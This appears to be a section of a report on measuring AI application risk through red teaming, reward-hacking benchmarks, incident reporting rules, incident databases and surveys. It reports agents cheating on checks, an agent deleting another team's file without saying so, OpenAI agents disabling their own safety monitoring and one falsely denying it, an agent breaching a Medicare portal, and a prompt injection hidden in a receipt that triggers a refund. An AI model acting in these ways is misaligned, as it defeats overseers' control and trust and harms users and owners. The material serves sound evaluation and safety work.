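Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) provide a numerical comparison in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied Crucible, a public site where people try to make protected LLMs reveal a secret or break some other rule. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

The researchers inferred who had used automation from the volume and timing of requests and from classifications by two LLMs. They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case.

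| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

People who used automation succeeded more often, but this may be partly because they were more skilled or more persistent. On the other hand, people had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in a few minutes, so the automated sessions probably include more of the hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. It is also uncertain which sessions were automated, since one LLM labeled 580 as automated and the other 881.

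Automated attackers also made more attempts. The paper gives averages of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated figure can't be right, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual figure is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, or nine times as many.

Results for single challenges are much weaker evidence. On one challenge, automation succeeded in 75% of cases and manual work in 8%. On another, automation did worse, succeeding in 25% of cases compared with 41% for manual work. Each of those two automated figures comes from only about four users.

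Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. One user solved a challenge by hand on the twelfth try, while an automated session on another challenge succeeded on the 614th. Few people would have kept going that long, which is probably the clearest advantage of automation in this study.

The shop can't use 69.5% as an estimate of its own risk, because the challenges were puzzles in which attackers knew there was something to find, and the models tested are now old.

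### What happens when the model is replaced

An agent can also fail a task without an attacker through reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on its work without doing what the user wanted. For example, the shop's agent might mark a dispute as resolved while the customer is still waiting for an answer, because its instructions reward closed cases.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to publish results from fixed benchmarks and red-teaming contests. One benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and measures how often the agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

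| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

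Because of these differences, changing the model in an application can change its risks. The shop could keep the same system prompt, documents and tools and still get an agent that cheats far more often. Even switching between two versions from one developer can have a large effect, as the scores for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 suggest. A switch can also reduce one risk and increase another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection but cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The shop therefore can't rely on its old red-teaming results after a switch and should repeat the tests even if the new model has one good score.

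The tracker is useful for choosing which models to try, but its percentages won't match the shop's own rate. Small gaps between models may also be due to chance, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If the shop let several agents read one another's work, testing one agent alone could greatly underestimate how often they cheat.

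Developers can also reduce cheating by making simple changes to the environment. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Such changes cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, without lowering the agents' task success.

Instructions alone are less dependable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The strictest instructions reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in some cases an instruction increased cheating in four of the models.

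### Why success rates are seldom comparable

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success. Making a chatbot say something rude is a different goal from making it pay out money, so a 10% attack success rate for the first goal on one application and a 2% rate for the second on another don't show which application is safer.

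The number of attempts can change the figure even more. On Crucible, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports on a public contest against 50 agents in which one chat in 25 produced a policy violation. The attack success rate was still 100%, presumably because every agent failed at some point. A supplier could report the failure rate for the same contest as either 4% or 100%.

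Scores for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL show the same problem. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded. Faisal reports 94.3% for the same model on indirect prompt injection, apparently the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. With an 11.4% success rate per attempt, that chance would be 84% if the attempts were independent, so the number of attempts could explain much of the gap, although the attackers' goals also differed.

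Rates also depend on the grader and the denominator. Kouremetis lists three figures for cheating on Cybench, the benchmark in that study. An audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The audits covered different models and looked for cheating in different ways. NIST warns that its counts show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

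Finally, the application or its model may have changed between two exercises. Crucible replaced the models behind some of its challenges during the study, so two results on the same challenge may come from different models. The most useful comparison for the shop is between the old and new versions of its own application, tested with the same goals, attacking program, grader and number of tries.

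### Why finding nothing proves little

On Crucible's hardest challenge, about 0.03% of 55,201 attempts succeeded. At that rate, a tester who made 1,000 attempts would have about a three-in-four chance of failing every time, and might then report that the safeguards worked.

A clean result can also come from a weak test. The attacking model may refuse to write hostile messages, or write poor ones, and the grader may miss a successful attack. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses the grading problem by building known shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Like the canary tokens that Dragos used, these shortcuts give clear evidence, but only of one kind of failure.

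The tasks may have been too easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, possibly because models stay honest when they can find an honest solution. If the shop tested its agent only on simple refunds, it would learn little about how the agent handles a dispute that involves three parcels and a gift card.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough input will elicit it. They conclude that the realistic aim is to make attacks unprofitable through repeated rounds of testing and repair. This aim suits a payment system better than a promise of perfect safety. A customer who has to send thousands of messages to win a $20 refund has little reason to try, but the same effort might be worthwhile if the assistant could refund $5,000.

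*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A report that gives the goals, attack methods and number of tries at least lets readers judge how hard the testers looked.

### Does automation only repeat known attacks?

Automated tools rely heavily on attacks that people have already discovered. PyRIT comes with stored prompts and published strategies, so an application that withstands them may still be vulnerable to a new attack. After the Changi Airport test, IMDA said future tests would benefit from more context-specific techniques.

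Known attacks are arguably still worth testing, since real attackers often use simple methods. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on models other than the one they were written for, so an attack from last year's contest may succeed against this year's application. Companies can also keep adding new attacks to their tests. Gray Swan, for example, collects them through public contests. In March 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

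An automated loop changes its inputs in response to the answers, so it can find combinations that nobody wrote down. This is a good reason to think automation can find new methods, but a weaker reason to think it can find new kinds of harm, because people set the goal and the grader's criteria. For example, a program built to detect forbidden refunds wouldn't flag a patronising tone.

### What human testers still contribute

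People therefore have to decide which harms to look for, and they are better than models at judging some of the answers. Microsoft's team found model graders adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it turned to experts.

Cultural knowledge also matters. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together experts from nine Asian countries to test models in their own languages. The experts first defined how stereotypes appear in each country, then looked for them in the models' answers. Gender bias was the most common type, and the models gave biased answers to everyday prompts as well as adversarial ones. An automated loop with criteria written for American English could easily have missed many of these answers.

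Red teaming can be distressing for testers. IMDA recommends limiting how long they are exposed to harmful material and giving them support, and Microsoft's team says they must be able to stop when they need to. Automation can spare testers some of the repetitive exposure, but people still have to read the cases that an automated grader can't judge.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) favours combining human and automated work. So do Mulla and colleagues, who suggest having people find a promising approach and software try many variations of it. This seems sensible, but the Crucible figures don't directly support it, because users who combined the two succeeded less often than those who only automated. The lower rate may be due to harder challenges rather than the combination, if some of these users turned to automation after failing by hand.

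## Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures in live use that testers did not anticipate. Before a failure can serve as evidence, someone has to notice it, record it, classify it, report it and analyse it, and information can get lost at each step. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the rules and published frameworks for all these steps in July 2026. They found the largest gaps in monitoring and reporting, where companies have no common standard.

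### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, defines an incident broadly as any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

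The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Air Canada's chatbot case shows how definitions of an incident differ. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) traces the case through public records. A passenger paid full fares after the chatbot gave him false advice about bereavement discounts, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both list the case, but it would probably not meet the EU's definition, even if it had happened in Europe, because the loss was too small to be serious harm to property.

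The first row of the table is the real case. The other two are invented.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger loses about C$800 | Incident | Incident | Probably not a serious incident |
| Staff correct the chatbot's answer before the passenger pays | Incident (near harm) | Not an incident | Not a serious incident |
| A hospital's triage chatbot gives advice that leads to a death | Incident | Incident | Serious incident |

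If Air Canada had recorded only incidents that met the OECD's or the EU's definition, it would have had no record of a wrong chatbot answer that staff corrected in time, even though the chatbot's error was the same as if no one had corrected it.

None of the definitions specifies how to count repeated failures. If the shop's assistant gives 40 customers the same wrong refund deadline, that could be one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their report template has a field for the number of users affected, so a company can file one report and still show the scale.

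### Noticing the failure

AI providers usually use several layers of monitoring to look for incidents. Filters check inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns. Each layer produces alerts that people must check. Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate, and to adjust the alert thresholds after any major change to the model or filters. Software may merge duplicate alerts but should never hide the most severe ones.

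Automated detection isn't enough, since people reported more than a third of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. The signs of one failure can also be spread across several companies. In the shop's case, the customer sees the wrong answer, the shop sees the tool calls and the model's provider sees the server, so they need a way to tell one another what they saw. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems.

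Near misses are especially easy to lose. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically as warnings, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

### Recording what happened

An investigator needs the technical log, but also needs to know who approved the release, which safeguards should have been in place and what had changed recently. A company that keeps only the chat transcript may be able to show that its assistant paid a wrong refund, but not that somebody had raised the refund limit the day before.

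Suppose the shop discovers that its assistant paid a refund because of an instruction hidden in a receipt. Using the main fields of Sidhu and colleagues' template, its first report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start date | 3 March (estimated) |
| Detection date | 19 March (known) |
| End date | Unknown |
| What the system did | Paid $400 for an order outside the refund period |
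| Model | Name and version, from the log |
| Deployment | Reads attachments; pays refunds without human approval |
| Impact | The shop lost $400; number of similar payments unknown |
| Suspected factors | Hidden text in the receipt; no limit on refunds |

The template separates the description of what happened from the suspected causes, so the shop can correct its explanation in a follow-up report without rewriting the description. First explanations are often wrong or incomplete, as Fireworks AI's first account of its breach was.

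Vague fields can make reports hard to compare. The European Commission's draft form has a field for an end date but doesn't specify whether this is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The shop might therefore enter either the day it blocks hidden text or the day it recovers the money.

Good records also create a privacy risk, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a failure may contain customers' names and complaints. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what is necessary and replacing names with pseudonyms, but they cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. A company must therefore decide how much detail to keep and for how long.

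### Classifying by cause and by harm

Some classifications sort incidents by cause. One classification on the AI Incident Database records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", because the cause is often unclear from news reports. Another, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

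Other classifications sort incidents by harm. The framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones. MIT also lists seven risk domains with 24 subdomains.

Sorting incidents by harm shows which harms recur, while sorting them by cause shows what needs repair. Suppose the shop has three privacy incidents in a year: a document search with excessive permissions, an advertising tracker on the chat page, and an email sent because of a prompt injection. Grouping them by harm shows managers that customers' data keeps leaking, but the three incidents have different causes and need different repairs. One cause can also produce several harms. An agent with too many permissions might leak an address one week and lose money the next.

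A team can record both, and the AI Incident Database hosts several classifications for this reason. None of them covers all its entries. Categories based on technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list drawn up before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs.

### Who must report under EU law

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. It requires a system's provider, meaning the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the time limits, which run from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident:

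| Type of incident | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits. In most cases the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete.

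The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Engineers naturally want to rewrite the system prompt as soon as they see a bad answer, so a team covered by this rule should decide in advance who can approve changes after an incident.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the provider's duties pass to a company that only uses the system if that company cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

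Article 73's starting date is confusing because the EU revised the Act in July 2026. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only the sections on high-risk systems. Article 73 is not in those sections, so it formally already applies. But the postponed sections contain the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 does not yet cover any systems.

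According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Guides written before the revision have outdated dates, including the European Commission's consultation page *AI Act* (2025), which gives August 2026.

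Many existing applications may remain exempt from the duty for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market when the rules start only if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. When one company develops both the model and the application, reports will generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

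The shop's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk because answering questions about orders is not a listed use, but a hiring tool built on the same model would count as high-risk.

### Laws for model developers and software makers

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

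It is less clear which events developers have to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says OpenAI filed a report the Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

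California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to developers of the most advanced models. Both use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
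- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law requires a company that builds an application on a rented model to report incidents.

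The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general cybersecurity law, may matter more to some application owners. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. A company that sells an AI application as software is more likely to come under this law than a shop that runs an assistant on its own website. A wrong refund deadline given by an assistant would not have to be reported under it, because that isn't a security incident.

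### What OpenAI's disclosures give and omit

Companies can also publish incidents voluntarily. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

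Outsiders could hardly have discovered such cases, because the evidence is in the company's own logs. The disclosures give other developers a failure mode to test for. The shop, for example, could tell its agent to clear up error messages, then check whether the agent left the monitoring on. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't explain the behaviour is also useful, because other developers then know not to assume the problem has been solved.

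Readers can't work out how often agents misbehave from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. They also can't tell which cases OpenAI missed or chose not to publish. A company that discloses more cases than its competitors may have worse agents, or it may look harder for problems and be more open about them.

Incident reports can also come too late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Researchers can learn from a case study months later, but the owner of a breached system needs to know immediately. Voluntary publication is therefore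 a poor substitute for a duty to notify those affected.

### How public databases collect cases

Most application owners publish nothing about their failures, so public incident databases rely heavily on news reports. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI research (HAI), compares the two incident databases it uses.

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Human editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved. This improves the quality of the entries but is slow, and the collection leans towards English-language media and prominent events.

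The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect cases from news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. It averaged 326 a month over the latest six months, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Most of that gap presumably comes from how the two collect cases.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers AI, algorithms and automation. It also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm.

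### Why 362 incidents is not a failure rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This increase is not enough to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous.

The database has no count of uses, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that the number of incidents per use fell by 22%.

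The number of incidents in public databases depends on press coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to make the news than one that misstates a refund deadline. More journalists covering AI would raise the count even if nothing else changed. Microsoft's internal records, which also include faults that harmed nobody, contain hundreds of thousands of incidents in AI services from less than four years, so public databases capture only a tiny part of what goes wrong.

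Near misses are largely absent, even though the definition allows them, because failures that harm nobody rarely make the news. If the shop's staff catch a wrong refund before the payment goes out, no reporter will hear about it.

It is also unclear how to group repeated events. One faulty model can harm thousands of people through hundreds of applications, and editors have to decide whether to record that as one entry or many. Their decision can change the total even if the harm is the same. The database also keeps adding incidents from earlier years, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 may still rise.

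Many entries aren't application failures. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025, two of which are frauds. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to impersonate a Chinese actor, and in the other, scammers set up fake shopping websites. The AI tools probably worked as the criminals wanted. The third incident is more relevant to someone running a chatbot. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters.

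The databases are therefore much better for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. The rise from 233 to 362 is notable, especially as the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp increase, but it could reflect more use, more attention, more harm or all three.

### How organisations respond to incidents

Public records also contain information about what happened after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. One news article represented each entry.

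The researchers used GPT-5-mini to list the responses that each article described. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting problem removed nine more, which left 6,893. The model then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from a list of 32 response types. The researchers took 23 of these types from an existing MIT list and added nine after reading the model's findings. The ranges below show how the results varied among the three databases.

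| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8% to 16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

News coverage also shapes these figures. The study probably overstates legal action and understates technical repairs, because lawsuits are public and a company may rewrite a system prompt without telling anyone. Denial is probably more common than 4%, since a company that says nothing rarely gives journalists anything to report. The study also counts announced plans as responses without checking whether the companies carried them out or whether they worked.

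Using one article per entry causes further problems. The Air Canada case appears three times, once from each database. AIAAIC's article reports that the tribunal ordered the airline to pay, while the OECD monitor's article reports that the airline did not grant the refund. A reader who saw only the second would get the outcome wrong.

To check the model's work, the researchers had a different model compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it judged 86.7% of them faithful. Two people also labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's labels. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the total number of distinct labels across both. If one person chooses "investigation" and "compensation" and another chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit", they share one label out of three and score 0.33.

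The agreement score between the two people was 0.66, and the model's scores with them were 0.76 and 0.81. The model's choices were therefore about as reasonable as a person's. But the people labelled the statements the model had extracted, not the articles themselves, so they could not catch extraction errors. One such error came from an article about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The study's labels suggest that someone restricted ChatGPT in response, but the article was referring to Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

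### From a report to the risk list and new tests

Studying many incidents can reveal common patterns, but a team usually has to study one incident closely to decide what to fix. Sidhu and colleagues describe fault-tree analysis, which starts from the failure and works back through the events that led to it. For the shop's wrong refund, the analysis might lead back to the hidden instruction, a failed check on tool calls and the missing refund limit.

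Published guidance covers the next steps in pieces. Article 73 requires an investigation, a risk assessment and a correction, a sensible order even for companies outside its scope. Sidhu and colleagues advise reviewing an application's risk rating, and how closely the company monitors it, whenever new signs of risk appear. IMDA's advice on retesting after a fix and adding questions from users' complaints applies here too. Applied to the refund, this advice could lead to the following changes:

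| What contributed | Entry on the risk list | New test |
|---|---|---|
| The model followed text in a receipt | Prompt injection through attachments | The original receipt, plus versions with the text hidden elsewhere |
| The check let the payment through | Refund check fails without blocking payment | Make the check time out and confirm that no money moves |
| No limit on refunds | Excessive agency | Request a refund above the new limit |

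The fixed test set should include both the original receipt and the variations, in case a filter has learned to recognise only that receipt. If the team still has a copy of the old version of the assistant, it should also run the new tests on that version, because a test that the faulty version passes would not have caught the incident.

The shop can also learn from other companies' incidents. After reading about Air Canada, it could ask its assistant about discounts that customers must claim before they buy, and check the answers against its policy. After reading about Grok, it could start rerunning its full test set whenever someone relaxes a filter. News reports rarely include the exact prompt or model version, so the team will usually have to write the test inputs itself.

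## Surveys, and where they disagree with incident records

Surveys can reveal failures that never reach the news or a company's own incident reports. They can also cover missing controls and the failures people worry about, even when no incident has occurred. But the answers depend on what respondents know, remember and are willing to admit.

### What organisations reported in 2024 and 2025

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 for HAI's AI Index. The respondents came from several regions and industries, but none were in China. The survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, so near misses don't count.

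| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **All organisations** | | |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| Had none | 89% | 87% |
| Didn't know | 3% | 5% |
| **Organisations with incidents** | | |
| 1 or 2 incidents | 42% | 29% |
| 3 to 5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6 to 9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Number unknown | 5% | 0% |

The percentages in the lower part of the table apply only to the 8% of organisations that had any incidents. The share of these with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which is a rise from 2.4% to 4% of all organisations.

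These percentages also come from very few organisations. The AI Index doesn't give the number of respondents, but it links to McKinsey's 2026 AI Trust Maturity Survey, which covered about 500 organisations and may be the same survey. If it is, 8% is about 40 organisations. The 2025 percentages fit a group of 38, with 19 in the middle category. The smallest group that fits the 2024 percentages is 64, also with 19 in that category. If those are the real numbers, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two years about one time in 20.

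The average number of incidents may not have risen, although Stanford HAI describes the results as an increase in the number of incidents. The share of affected organisations with only one or two incidents fell, but so did the share with six or more, from 24% to 21%.

In the same small group, the share of organisations that rated their own incident response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. They may have handled incidents worse or started to expect more of themselves.

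### Incidents that never become public

The survey is weak evidence of a trend but much better evidence that public databases miss most incidents. Suppose the 2025 group did consist of 38 organisations. If each had the fewest incidents its category allows, the total is 11 × 1 + 19 × 3 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 10, or 128. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide that year. About 500 organisations would therefore have had more than a third as many incidents as the database recorded, even though many of its entries are frauds rather than failures of a company's application. The comparison is rough, because the survey's answers may not cover exactly one calendar year.

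The survey and the database also seem to disagree about the trend. The share of surveyed organisations with an incident stayed at 8%, while the database's count rose by 55%. Both can be right, since the survey measures how many organisations had an incident, while the database counts events that someone submitted and editors accepted. The survey's sample of 500 is also too small to rule out a moderate change. With 40 affected organisations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 6% to 11%.

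### Missing controls

A company without a limit on refunds may go years without an incident, so the missing limit won't appear in its records, but it can appear in answers to a survey. In the AI Index survey, for example, the share of organisations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, and the share with no designated owner for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%.

Respondents also chose the risks they considered relevant and the ones they were actively mitigating. The table gives some of the 2025 results.

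| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

Of the 15 risks in the survey, autonomous or unintended actions had the largest gap between concern and action. About a third of the organisations that worried about an application acting on its own were doing nothing about it. Sixty-two percent of respondents said security and risk concerns were an obstacle to using agents at full scale.

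A low figure in the first column is harder to interpret. Some of the 56% who did not consider autonomous actions relevant may not use agents. Others may use them without having thought about the risk, and the survey would record their lack of knowledge as a lack of concern.

"Actively mitigated" is also vague. A company that tests every change against 2,000 questions and one that once sent its staff a memo could both answer yes. Ontario's approval process for AI projects had a tracking stage with no set roles or deadlines, and an official could truthfully have described it as a control.

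### Why survey answers can be wrong

Business leaders hear about only some of the failures in their organisations, so survey respondents may not know of an incident. The patient-safety form at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had no category for AI, so a leader there could have answered "no incidents" in good faith. The 87% of respondents who answered no were not aware of any incident, but their organisations may still have had one.

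Another result of the survey raises the same doubt. In 2025, 25% of respondents said that their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, but only 8% reported any incidents in either year. So most of the 25% must come from organisations that reported no incidents in 2025 or didn't know whether they'd had any. Some may have had incidents before 2024, and others may be crediting their policies with preventing incidents that wouldn't have happened anyway.

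**The people who reply may differ from those who don't.** Suppose a researcher surveys 5,000 companies, of which 1,000 have had an incident. Companies with incidents are reluctant to discuss them, so only 4% reply, compared with 11.5% of the rest. The researcher gets 40 replies from the first group and 460 from the second, and reports an incident rate of 8% when the true rate is 20%. The bias can also go the other way if people with a bad experience are keener to talk about it. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two groups would still reply at different rates.

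**Respondents may interpret "incident" differently.** The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers indirect harm to property. If a shop's AI assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline and the customer loses $20, one manager might call that an incident and another a complaint.

**The sponsor may have a commercial interest.** McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it benefits when they decide their governance needs work. That doesn't make the figures false. The flat 8% is hardly alarming, and the average score for responsible AI rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. A sponsor has more influence over which questions are asked and which results are headlined than over the figures themselves, so the full tables are a better guide than the summary.

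### Which failures the public recognises

Companies also depend on customers to report problems, which works only if customers can recognise them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 960 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific.

The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios covering 12 failure modes, such as hallucination, poor data and malicious use. Each scenario began with an ordinary task, such as looking for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and then described how the AI failed. The AI was usually a fictional chatbot called Waso, because participants' opinions of a real product such as ChatGPT might have influenced their answers. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random and asked participants which failures and risks they were aware of, how likely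 the failures seemed and who should deal with them.

Most participants knew about failures visible in an answer, such as hallucinations. They were often unaware of failures caused by earlier decisions, such as how a developer collected data or released its product. Many thought users and the public should help address the risks, along with government and industry.

The shop can therefore learn about some failures from complaints, but almost nothing about others. A customer can notice a wrong refund deadline, but can't see that the shop changed its system prompt without testing it, or that a tracker on the chat page is sending conversations to an advertising company. Li and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may lack the vocabulary to report the harms they do encounter.

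The study recruited participants through Prolific, where people sign up to take part in online studies, so they are probably more comfortable with computers than the average customer. If each participant saw one scenario, about 40 people answered each, and a result of 50% for a single scenario could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. The researchers based the scenarios on publicly reported incidents, so the study can't show whether people would recognise a failure that has never made the news. They also left out attacks through adversarial prompts, which they thought overlapped with other failure modes, so the study doesn't show whether the public knows about prompt injection.

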